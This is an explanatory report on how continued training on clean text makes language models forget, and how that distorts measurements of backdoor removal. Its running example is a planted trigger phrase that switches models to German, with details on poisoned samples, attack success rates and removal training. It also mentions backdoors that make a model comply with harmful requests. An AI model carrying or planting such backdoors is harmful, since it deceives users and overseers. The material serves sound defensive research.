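# Forgetting under continued training on clean data, and how it distorts measurements of behaviour removal

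## What does it mean for a model to forget a behaviour?

In machine learning, forgetting happens when further training on other material makes a model lose something it had learned. A language model can lose a skill, a phone number it had memorised, or a habit of answering a particular phrase in a particular way. Sometimes the loss is unwanted, as when a company trains its model on medical text and finds that it has become worse at arithmetic. Sometimes people want the loss because the model has learned something harmful. It then matters whether the behaviour went away because of what they did or whether any further training would have had the same effect.

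### How training changes a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which number from hundreds of millions to many billions. This one set of weights holds the model's grammar, facts and odd habits.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step the computer runs a batch of text through the model and compares the prediction at every position with the token that actually came next. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. For one token it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The computer then works out the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise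 if that weight rose a little, and moves every weight a small way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. (Practical training programs also rescale the gradient for each weight, but the idea is the same.) The gradient depends only on the current batch, so nothing in the update rule protects what the model learned from earlier batches.

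Model builders run this loop in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The weights start out random, and the model learns to predict a very large amount of general text. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* when they trained a model of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. Continued pretraining is more next-word training on general text, starting from a model that is already trained. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, specialised dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. Only the data, the learning rate and the number of steps change between stages. The arithmetic of each step stays the same, so a model can forget in any stage.

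### A model that switches to German

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained models to write ordinary English until they meet the words "Duende Lagom Boketto", and then to continue in German. They took English web pages, cut about one in a hundred off after 25 to 50 words, and added the three trigger words and a German continuation. At a learning rate of 0.00003, 50 training steps were enough for the models to learn this behaviour. Each step covered about 4.2 million tokens (1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens).

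Such a habit is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers worry about backdoors because model builders collect training data from the public web, where anyone can post text. The German switch is a harmless stand-in for dangerous backdoors, such as a phrase that makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. It is also easy to detect, so experiments often use it. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduced a family of English-French models, planted two of these switches during pretraining, one to French and one to German, using 25,600 doctored samples for each.

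The standard measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the behaviour appears. Bouger and colleagues added the trigger to 1,000 texts that they had not used in training, had the model write 25 tokens after each, and used a language-identification program to label the results. Their ASR is the percentage labelled German. For their own German-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues also measured how often the model stays in English when the prompt contains no trigger, and when it contains a similar-looking but different phrase. These checks distinguish a working backdoor from a model that has started to write German everywhere, which would also have an ASR of 100%.

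To remove the habit, Bouger and colleagues inserted the same three trigger words into new English texts and kept the English continuations, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. This is targeted removal, which means training on data, or with a loss, chosen to eliminate one behaviour. People also call it unlearning, a broader term for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The alternative is to train on clean data, text that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and see whether the backdoor weakens by itself, a process called natural forgetting.

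### Where the term "catastrophic forgetting" comes from

Psychologists found the problem in much smaller networks. At the end of the 1980s, many of them hoped that artificial neural networks could model human memory, including the well-studied way that new learning interferes with old memories. In a classic 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then gave them the same syllables with new adjectives. The participants gradually forgot the old pairs.

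McCloskey and Cohen tried something similar on a network in 1989. The results here come from French's (1999) review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first trained on 17 sums involving one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right. It then trained on 17 sums involving two. Within five passes through the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After ten passes it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of the old sums right. The same collapse appeared when McCloskey and Cohen imitated the syllable experiment more closely.

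Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reported that a range of networks rapidly forgot well-learned items. He tried several modifications, including a network with some memory already built in, but none solved the problem. French attributed the forgetting to the networks' single set of shared weights, which also lets them generalise.

The word "forgetting" is also used for language models with billions of weights, where it can mislead because the sums experiment was close to a worst case. According to French, new material is most likely to wipe out old learning when its inputs are very similar to the old ones and its outputs are quite different. Targeted removal fits this description because it trains a different continuation for the same trigger, but clean data does not, since the trigger never occurs in it. French also cites work from 1993 in which the interference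 disappeared once a network had first trained on a random sample from a well-structured domain, and pretraining on human language is at least similar to that. The loss of the sums is therefore not enough reason to expect a backdoor to vanish in fifteen steps of training on ordinary text.

Early studies also showed that how much a network seems to have forgotten depends on the measure. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff counted an item as forgotten when the network's output was no longer close enough to the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead timed how long the network took to relearn the old material, a test that Ebbinghaus had devised for human memory in the nineteenth century. Networks that had apparently lost everything often relearned it very quickly. Later work showed that this doesn't always happen, but it happens often enough that most discussions of forgetting now include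 both measures.

### Three losses under one name

Most researchers still use "forgetting" to mean losing a task or skill. They measure it by giving the model the same test before and after the new training and taking the difference in scores. Bouger and colleagues did this with HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and MMLU, three standard multiple-choice tests, to check that their interventions had not damaged the models in general. But new training can also improve performance on old tasks, which specialists call backward transfer, so a steady score may hide losses on some questions behind gains on others.

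A memorised example is a different thing to lose. Here the question is whether the model still carries a specific piece of its training data, and that takes some care to define, because a model may complete a sentence correctly without ever having memorised it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey, collect the competing definitions. The most careful one, which they take from Feldman, compares two sets of models:

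memorisation of an example = P(right answer, trained with the example) − P(right answer, trained without it)

Suppose that models whose training data included a certain phone number complete it correctly 90% of the time, and that models trained on everything else do so 2% of the time. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.88. For a sentence like "the capital of France is Paris", both figures would be near 100% and the score near zero, as it should be. Computing this score requires training the second set of models. A measure that takes less compute is whether the model's top guess is the true next token, but Wei and colleagues fairly object that this is just accuracy. A third approach tests extraction by giving the model the beginning of a string that occurred only a few times in the training data and checking whether it produces the rest. On any of these measures, the model is forgetting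 the example if the score falls during later training.

This report concerns the third kind of loss, the loss of a conditional behaviour such as a backdoor. Like a memorised example, such a behaviour can come from a tiny part of the training data. But it also generalises as a skill does, and the German switch works on texts the model has never seen. Unlike either, it has almost no effect on ordinary test results, because those tests do not contain the trigger. A researcher who tracks only the loss on clean text could therefore fail to notice when the model learns the behaviour and when it forgets it.

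ASR has its own weakness because it counts only successes and failures. In the tests that Bouger and colleagues ran, the model always wrote its most probable next token. If the only candidates after the trigger are a German word and an English one, and further training cuts the German word's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the output is still German and the ASR does not change. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49, however, switches the output to English. A backdoor can therefore weaken for a long time without changing the ASR and then seem to collapse. This also means that a decay curve for memorised text, which is based on probabilities, need not have the same shape as one for a backdoor, which is based on counts.

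### Forgetting as a failure of self-consistency

Each of these measures depends on a particular test, string or trigger. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition meant to fit any learner and any task, without counting justified changes in prediction as forgetting. The learner generates data from its current predictions and updates on that data by its usual rule. Its new predictions are then averaged over all the data it might have generated. This data contains no new information, so if the average prediction differs from the prediction before the update, the update itself has destroyed information.

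For example, a learner that has seen a coin land heads three times and tails once puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, by the standard Bayesian calculation with no initial preference. If it then imagines that toss and updates on the result, it has a 2/3 chance of imagining heads and raising its estimate to 5/7, and a 1/3 chance of imagining tails and lowering it to 4/7. Its average estimate is 10/21 + 4/21 = 14/21, which is still 2/3, so on average it has lost nothing.

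Another learner stores one weight, the log-odds of heads, and updates it by a gradient step with a learning rate of 1. It starts from the same 2/3. Imagining heads moves its estimate to about 0.736, and imagining tails moves it to about 0.507, for a weighted average of 0.660. On average, the estimate moves slightly towards even odds without any evidence.

Sanati and colleagues turn the gap into a measure, the propensity to forget after k updates:

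Γₖ(t) = D( q ‖ q*ₖ )

Here q is the learner's distribution over future data before the imagined updates, q*ₖ is the average distribution after k of them, and D is some measure of the difference between two distributions. They prove that for exact Bayesian updating, under some technical assumptions, Γ is zero at every time and for every k, even when the learner's model of the world is wrong. The only other rule they found with this property is to ignore new data altogether, and gradient descent does not have it. In their experiments, mostly on small networks and simple tasks, forgetting was present even when the data came from one unchanging source, and it rose sharply when the task changed. The networks that forgot least were not the ones that learned most efficiently, so some forgetting seems to be part of how such networks adapt.

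This definition will not replace ASR. It describes the learner's predictions as a whole, not its response to any single trigger, and those experiments had no planted backdoors. But it does clarify the difference between the two kinds of training. Targeted removal is largely new learning, because English text after "Duende Lagom Boketto" is evidence about what follows those words, and even a perfect Bayesian would revise its expectations on reading it. Clean text provides almost no evidence about the trigger, although page after page of English that stays English is faint evidence against sudden switches. If the backdoor weakens anyway during clean training, most of that is forgetting in the strict sense, a by-product of the update rule.

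In a removal run both can happen at once, and the ASR alone is not enough to tell them apart. A behaviour that weakens during removal training might have weakened anyway, because continued training on clean data can also lower the ASR. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on clean examples as a simple baseline for removing backdoors, and Souly and colleagues saw the ASR of their German switch slowly decline when they continued pretraining on clean text.

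## Why does training on unrelated text weaken what was learned earlier?

Clean text never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly correct a backdoor. But the weights that make the model switch to German also help produce ordinary English, and every training step on ordinary English changes some of them. Whether these changes weaken the backdoor depends first on their direction.

### Gradient interference

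Let L_old be the loss on something the model learned earlier, such as German text after "Duende Lagom Boketto", and let g_old be the gradient of that loss. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on a new batch. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η takes the weights from θ to

θ′ = θ − η g_new

For a small step, the change in the old loss is close to its slope times the distance moved. With many weights, that means multiplying the slope for each weight by the change in that weight and adding up the results, which is the dot product of the two lists of numbers:

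L_old(θ′) − L_old(θ) ≈ g_old · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g_old · g_new)

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate. If the dot product is positive, a step that lowers the loss on the new text also lowers the loss on the old behaviour, which *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls synergy. If it is negative, the step raises the old loss, which is interference.

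Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients of the old and new losses are g_old = (2, 0) and g_new = (−1, 3). Their dot product is −2, so one gradient step on the new loss at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.02. The second weight moves three times as far as the first, but this doesn't add to the increase because the old loss is flat in that direction. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to forgetting unless its direction is also known.

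For a rare trigger, the dot product of the two gradients can be close to zero, partly because two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√d, which is about 0.00003 for a billion weights. Real gradients are less independent because they come from the same network, but they can still be nearly orthogonal. The trigger also helps to isolate the behaviour. In an ordinary layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds it, so if some units respond only to "Duende Lagom Boketto", clean text produces almost no gradient for the weights that lead out of them.

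A well-learned behaviour has a small gradient as well. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of the right token is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. At p = 0.5 the slope is −0.5, and at p = 0.99 it is −0.01, fifty times smaller. The same goes for the new text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, prove for a simplified linear network that the combined gradient of the common tasks cannot exceed a limit set by how much of those tasks the network has yet to explain. Once it has learned them well, they stop overwriting the features of rare tasks. (This is also their explanation for why size might help.)

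A dot product of zero does not make a backdoor safe forever. Suppose the model has learned the German switch so well that its loss sits at a minimum, with g_old equal to zero. The first-order change then vanishes, and the next term takes over:

½ η² (g_new · H g_new)

H describes the curvature of the old loss. At a minimum of that loss, the curvature term cannot be negative, because a small step in any direction either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. Ordinary text never becomes fully predictable, so individual batches keep changing the weights even when the average update is near zero. These changes can slowly move the model away from the minimum, and clean text provides no training signal to move it back.

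Ordinary skills such as arithmetic and grammar, by contrast, rely on weights that are active on most text, so their dot products with a new batch can be large, whether positive or negative. Narrow training data, such as the second set of sums in the 1989 experiment, can ruin a skill within a few passes while barely affecting a backdoor. Broad web text contains plenty of grammar and some arithmetic, so training on it rehearses those skills but not the backdoor. Whether the skill or the backdoor lasts longer therefore depends a good deal on what the clean data contains.

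Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, extend this picture from a single step to a whole training run. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a table of dot products between the gradients of the network's outputs on different inputs. Each entry gives the effect that a step on one input has on the prediction for another. The theory assumes that these gradients stay fixed during training, which is approximately true of extremely wide networks. Predictions then change in a straight line as the weights change, and the total damage becomes something one can calculate. Doan and colleagues count forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the predictions on old inputs. For one new dataset, they show that

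forgetting ≤ σ² × cos²(angle) × r²

Here σ measures how strongly the old predictions depend on the weights along their most important direction. The angle is the smallest one between the space of gradients from the old data and that from the new data. The last factor, r, is the model's rescaled error on the new data before training on it. There is no forgetting if the two spaces are perpendicular or if the model already predicts the new data perfectly. This fits French's worst case, since similar inputs make the angle small and different outputs make r large.

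The bound has limits because the gradients of a real language model change during training, a squared change in prediction counts improvements as forgetting, and later data can cancel earlier drift. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tests overlap more directly in language models. It freezes the components that matter for both of two tasks, then fine-tunes the rest of the model on one task. In every combination of model and tasks, performance on the other task was better than after normal fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. So overlap causes some of the forgetting, but the range is so wide that it is hard to say how much.

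Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that replaces the raw gradient with an average of recent gradients, divided for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. The derivation still holds with the actual update u in place of g_new, but the dot product can change sign. Suppose g_old is (1, −2) and g_new is steadily (3, 1). The dot product is +1, so plain gradient descent would slightly improve the old behaviour. Adam rescales (3, 1) to about (1, 1), the dot product becomes −1, and the old behaviour gets worse. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) therefore compares the old gradients with the displacement the optimiser produced, including its momentum and scaling. Several well-known methods for preventing forgetting use only raw gradients, so they can miss cases like this one.

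### Weight decay

Weight decay needs no interference at all. It is a rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and AdamW, the version of Adam that most language-model training uses, applies it separately from the gradient. With a decay setting of λ, one step is

θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) θ_{t−1} − η_t u_t

An update made at step 1 goes through the shrinking factor at step 2, again at step 3, and so on. After T further steps, the share of it that remains in the weights is

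(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

If the learning rate is constant, the fraction of an old update that remains after T steps is (1 − ηλ)^T, which is very close to e^(−ηλT) and reaches one half when ηλT equals ln 2, or 0.693. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step leaves 99.997% of the old update, and half of it is gone after about 23,100 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00003, halving it takes about 231,000 steps. Bouger and colleagues used that lower rate, and at their batch size 231,000 steps would require around 970 billion tokens. Over the 50 steps in which their models learned the German switch, a weight decay of 0.1 would remove only 0.015% of an old update. Weight decay can therefore cause meaningful forgetting in a long pretraining run, but it causes almost none in a short removal run.

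Weight decay shrinks the weights behind English grammar just as fast as those behind a backdoor. Training on new text continually rebuilds the grammar, but nothing in clean data rebuilds the response to the backdoor's trigger. Decay therefore erodes whatever the current data does not support.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how well this factor predicts real forgetting. They took a model with 124 million parameters that had seen some benchmark questions 144 times during training, then continued training from the same point with four decay settings, keeping everything else the same. They measured forgetting by the gap in loss between those questions and similar ones the model had never seen. Stronger decay produced much faster forgetting. Their plot of the decline covers 62,500 steps at a decay of 0.1, the usual value, but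 only 120 steps for the fastest of the four runs.

In all four runs, the gap closed faster than the cumulative weight decay factor predicts, so something besides weight decay was contributing. A further run without weight decay confirmed this, because the model still forgot a great deal, only somewhat more slowly. Bordt and colleagues measure training in Chinchilla multiples, each about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 2.5 billion tokens for this model. After five more multiples of clean text, the model trained with normal decay had lost its whole accuracy advantage on the repeated questions, while the model trained without decay kept a small but statistically significant advantage.

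They treat the factor as a minimum speed of forgetting. Anyone can compute it for a large model from the learning-rate schedule and the decay setting alone. For OLMo-7B, an open model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, the factor drops to about zero by the end of training for all updates from the first 40% of the run. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, if its decay was 0.1, the same is true of the first 10%.

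Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that these two estimates are heuristic. An early example changes the weights at which every later gradient is computed, so it can still influence the model after its own contribution to the weights has gone. Bordt and colleagues also tested only benchmark questions. If a backdoor is learned early in a long run, most of the original updates that produced it have probably decayed by the end, but that alone does not show that the behaviour has disappeared.

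### Tokens that the new text leaves out

A third cause has to do with the vocabulary of the new data. At the end of a language model sits a large table with one row of numbers for each token, known as the output embeddings. To score a token t, the model takes the dot product of that token's row, w_t, with a list of numbers h that summarises the text so far. A function called the softmax then turns all the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss for one row is

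(p_t − 1) h if t is the token that actually came next, and p_t h if it is any other token

Since training moves against the gradient, the correct token's row in the output matrix moves towards the hidden state h, and all the other rows move away from it. A common token's row moves towards h at some steps and away at others, but the row of a token that never occurs in the new data only moves away, so that token's score falls.

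These pushes are tiny, because p_t for such a token is tiny, and in plain gradient descent they would hardly matter. But Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. When the gradient has the same sign at every step, the two are about equal, so the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate. A steady gradient of 0.000001 then moves its weight almost as far as a steady gradient of 0.001. Adam also adds a constant ε to the denominator, but its usual value, 0.00000001, is too small to hold back the smaller gradient.

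*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced a large part of forgetting to this drift. They continued training existing models on 40 million tokens of new material, mainly Korean, without mixing in any of the old data. After the Korean runs, they measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English and computer code. To find which weights were responsible, they divided them into input embeddings (the table that turns incoming tokens into numbers), output embeddings and everything in between, and split each group again by typical gradient size. They then repeated the training with one group frozen and checked how much of the forgetting went away.

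Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed between 31% and 51% of the forgetting in five of the six models, and those models still learned Korean just as well. Doing the same to the input embeddings had almost no effect. Freezing any weights restricts a model somewhat, so Han and colleagues also froze an equal number of weights in the middle of the network, which removed only 0.4% to 12.3% of the forgetting. The sixth and smallest model, Pythia-160M, broke down completely at the learning rate they had chosen for it, but showed the same pattern as the others at a lower rate. Switching off weight decay made no clear difference, as one would expect in runs this short.

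They then raised ε to 0.0001 for the output embeddings alone. With this setting, a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 still makes 91% of its normal step, but one with a gradient of 0.000001 makes only 1%. The change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models from four families, again without harming the new learning. It has to be in place during training, since undoing the drift afterwards recovered less than 5%. Han and colleagues found that the same rows had picked up smaller changes that partly compensated for the drift, so a later edit either removes those changes too or leaves them in place with no drift to offset.

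The results for Pythia, a family of models with the same design at different sizes, look at first like good news for large models:

| Model | New tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Rise in old loss | Rise with higher ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.247 | 0.00003 | 1.448 | 0.388 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 0.664 | 0.373 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0.473 | 0.261 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.006 | 0.00003 | 0.109 | 0.044 |
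| Pythia-12B | 0.003 | 0.00003 | 0.101 | 0.035 |

Forgetting falls by a factor of 14 from the smallest model to the largest. But every model was trained on the same 40 million tokens, so the largest received about a seventieth as much new text per parameter as the smallest. Han and colleagues argue that the big models forgot little because they were trained on little new text for their size, and that longer training only delays the forgetting. In runs scheduled for 160 million tokens, the increase in loss on the old data went from 0.238 after 40 million tokens to 0.305 at the end for the 6.9B model, and from 0.044 to 0.076 for the 12B model.

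This only partly supports their argument. The 6.9B model's loss had already risen by 0.311 after 80 million tokens and then stayed level, and the 12B model's loss barely changed after 120 million. By the end of its longer run, the 6.9B model had received 0.023 new tokens per parameter, close to the 1.4B model's 0.028 in the table, but its loss had risen by 0.305, compared with 0.473 for the 1.4B model. The larger model's size could explain the difference, but the 1.4B model also trained at more than three times the learning rate. The experiment does show that a short run can make a large model look more resistant to forgetting than it is. It cannot separate the effect of size from that of exposure, and Han and colleagues accept that the table alone does not either.

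The other comparison is between kinds of new data. For Pythia models, the share of correct next tokens in the old material that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new material was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting in the 410M model followed the same order, at 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657. The jump for Korean is partly due to a learning rate over three times higher. At the lower rate, the model forgot roughly a quarter as much, which narrows the gap but preserves the order. When the new data was Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, freezing the whole output table removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two Pythia models tested. Most of the forgetting that could be located was in the middle of the network. This cause therefore matters mainly when part of the vocabulary is rare in the new data.

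None of these experiments included a backdoor, but the mechanism has a fairly clear implication for the German switch. Clean English text rarely contains tokens that belong only to German, so their rows would drift and their scores would fall in every context, including after the trigger. The ASR could then fall even if the model recognised "Duende Lagom Boketto" as well as before. Recognition depends partly on the input embeddings, which receive a gradient only when their token occurs, though the two effects mix in models that use a single table for input and output. A backdoor that responds in everyday English, for example by complying with a harmful request, would not be suppressed in this way. If this is right, experiments that use a language switch and English-only clean data may exaggerate how quickly other backdoors fade. Adding a little German to the clean data would be a simple way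 to check.

### How far the outputs move

The causes so far concern weights and gradients. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for something simpler that would predict forgetting from the outside, whatever the training method. The best predictor they found was how much the model's outputs had changed on the new task, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, it is

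KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln( π₀(y) / π(y) )

The sum is over all possible outputs y. The original model gives y probability π₀(y), and the trained model gives it probability π(y). Shenfeld and colleagues average this sum over prompts from the new task. The result is zero if training has not changed the probabilities, and large if the trained model rarely produces outputs that the original would often produce.

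The main test used a small network and pictures of handwritten digits. The new task was to tell even from odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so "8" was as good an answer as "4" for a picture of a 4. Suppose the network starts by giving each of these two answers a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence is zero if training leaves those probabilities unchanged, but 1.61 if training shifts them to 0.99 for "4" and 0.01 for "8", even though the network is no more accurate than before.

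The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothes, and forgetting meant a loss of accuracy on those. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on the digits in several ways, with about 500 runs for each. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the runs from all the methods fell on a single curve that explained 96% of the variation. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it, and changes in the network's internal activity explained 52% to 55%. The weaker relationship between weight change and forgetting is consistent with the two-weight example above, where the larger movement was the harmless one.

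Shenfeld and colleagues developed this test to explain a difference between two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They applied both to Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no change on older benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning could match it on the new task only by losing much of the old performance, most noticeably in mathematics.

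They argue that reinforcement learning forgets less because it mostly reweights answers the model was already likely to give, which keeps the KL divergence low. The answers used for supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and science came from other models and could be very different from anything Qwen would have written. Reinforcement learning forgot as little when they removed its penalties for wrong answers, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning also lacks, while a method that learned from fixed good and bad answers forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the penalties are not why reinforcement learning forgets less.

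The most convincing check came from the digits experiment, where it was possible to calculate which correct labels would change the network's outputs least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage therefore comes from the answers that the model trains on, and reinforcement learning is one way of getting suitable ones. There is also a proof that reinforcement learning ends up at the correct solution with the smallest divergence, but neural networks generally do not satisfy its assumption about the set of possible models.

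KL divergence predicts forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why larger shifts damage old knowledge. One of their experiments suggests that interference is involved. They compared the updates from individual training steps on the digits with the gradient of the loss on clothes. Steps that changed the outputs more also tended to point more in the direction that made the network worse at clothes. KL divergence predicted forgetting less closely in language models, where it explained 71% of the variation, and they did not test very large models.

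This suggests that forgetting from clean data depends on the kind of text as well as the amount. Text similar to what the model trained on before should change its outputs little and cause little forgetting, while the same number of steps on unfamiliar text should cause more. It is less certain that the rule extends to backdoors, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with tests of broad abilities. Those abilities share many weights with the new task, while a backdoor with a rare trigger may share very few.

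## How fast do memorised examples fade?

Researchers have to measure how long forgetting takes, because knowing why a model forgets is not enough to predict it. They put something into the training data, stop showing it to the model, and keep testing for it while training continues. Many of the careful measurements use memorised examples, which are easy to plant. A backdoor may fade differently, but the curves for memorised examples show which conditions speed up or slow forgetting.

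### Forgettable and unforgettable examples

In an early study of image recognition, *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded a forgetting event whenever a network classified a training picture correctly and then got it wrong the next time it came up. They called a picture unforgettable if the network learned it and never got it wrong again. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training pictures were unforgettable in all five runs. Scrambling the pixels of every digit in the same way lowered this to 75.3%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the figure was 31.3%.

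The pictures that networks kept forgetting tended to be odd ones, such as a truck against a brown background. Toneva and colleagues also randomly changed the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and none of the mislabelled pictures was unforgettable. This makes sense if training on one example helps the network remember similar ones. Every other photograph of a plane helps the network recognise a typical plane, but only the mislabelled picture itself trains the network to call that particular plane a frog.

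These counts do not give a decay curve, because the network saw every picture again on each pass through the data. In an experiment that comes closer, Toneva and colleagues split 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at random into two halves and trained on each half in turn for 20 passes. While the network trained on one half, it lost some accuracy on the other, even though both halves came from the same source.

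In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) trained ten networks on half of the 100 image classes in CIFAR-100, and then on the other half. The networks usually still remembered images they had learned early after the second stage, but often forgot those they had learned late soon after the switch. The correlation between learning speed and the share of networks that still remembered an image was 0.995. Hacohen and Tuytelaars seem to have averaged over groups of images, which makes the relationship look tighter than it would for single images. Even so, the results show that one average forgetting curve can combine examples that fade at very different speeds.

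### Looking for traces of an example

Accuracy is a rough test of memory, since a network that has learned what dogs look like can classify a photo of one correctly without remembering that photo. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) instead tested whether an attacker could still find traces of an example in the model. They define an example as forgotten after k training steps if a given privacy attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate α. For membership inference, an attack that guesses whether an example was in the training data, α could be 50%, the success rate of random guessing.

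They trained pairs of models on the same ordinary data, adding a small set of injected examples for one model in each pair. They then continued training both models on the ordinary data alone, and at each stage used the attack to try to identify which model had seen the injected examples. Changes that the later training caused in both models therefore did not count as forgetting.

In one test they took an image classifier halfway through its training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and showed it a batch of new pictures ten times. They tracked the attack's precision, how often it was right when it identified a picture as injected. Precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% and about 50,000 to reach 65%. For pictures the model had seen only once, precision was lower after 200 steps than it was after 20,000 steps for pictures seen ten times.

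A second test used a speech recognition model and artificial sentences, called canaries. The figures here are for canaries with 20 copies in the training data, which the model went through many times before Jagielski and colleagues took the canaries out at step 50,000. The measure was exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true canary)

The rank comes from sorting all possible canaries by the model's loss, lowest first. An exposure of 14 means the true canary ranks in roughly the top 1 in 16,000. In the first 10,000 steps after the canaries left the training data, average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6, or about the top 1 in 49. It took another 40,000 steps to fall to roughly 2, only slightly above the level for sentences the model was never trained on.

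The third test, on a language model with 110 million parameters, is weaker evidence about speed because the model memorised very little of the canaries, which were strings of random tokens. Exposure only reached about 2 before returning to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps.

Jagielski and colleagues found that ImageNet models took longer to forget hard pictures than easy ones, which seems to contradict the two studies above. The likely explanation is that they measured something different. A network may soon misclassify an unusual picture after it leaves the training data. But a model that once saw the picture can remain measurably different from one that never did, because nothing else in the data teaches the same thing. An easy picture leaves little trace because both models classify it correctly anyway. In one comparison, accuracy on pictures shown ten times had levelled off after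 20,000 steps, which would suggest the model had forgotten them completely, but the attack still had a precision of 70%.

When an example appeared in training mattered less than one might expect. On ImageNet, models remembered later pictures somewhat longer, but the effect levelled off. The language model showed no clear trend. In the speech test, later canaries had also been in the training data for longer, so the test could not separate the effect of recency from that of repetition.

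A sudden change in the learning rate had a much clearer effect. In the ImageNet runs, the rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the data, here about 5,000 steps). Pictures injected just before the drop faded much more slowly, because each later update was only a tenth as large as the one that had memorised them. Pictures injected just after it faded unusually fast for about two epochs, perhaps because the network had not yet settled. Raising or lowering the rate for the whole run made little difference, since this changes both the learning and the later interference.

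Some of this forgetting depends on what the attacker knows. In a small experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the full training set and the exact order of the batches. The attacker could then replay the whole run with and without the injected examples, and could tell the two models apart with 97% accuracy even after 95 epochs. The random order of the later data hid the trace of the injected examples from attackers without this knowledge. A failed attack therefore shows only that the trace has become hard to find.

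### Benchmark questions in a language model

Bordt and colleagues' experiment on contaminated benchmarks gives clearer evidence for language. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on educational web pages for 15 Chinchilla multiples, or about 37 billion tokens. Between the first and second multiples, they scattered questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through the text, some four times and others up to 144. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the training data. They also removed near-duplicates, because a model could otherwise learn the answer to one question from another.

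The loss gap between the repeated and held-out questions peaked at the end of the second multiple and then shrank. After one further multiple of clean text, the gap was much smaller, but the model still did better on every group of repeated questions than on the held-out ones, even the group it had seen only four times. After five further multiples, it was no more accurate on any repeated group than on the held-out questions, including the group it had seen 144 times.

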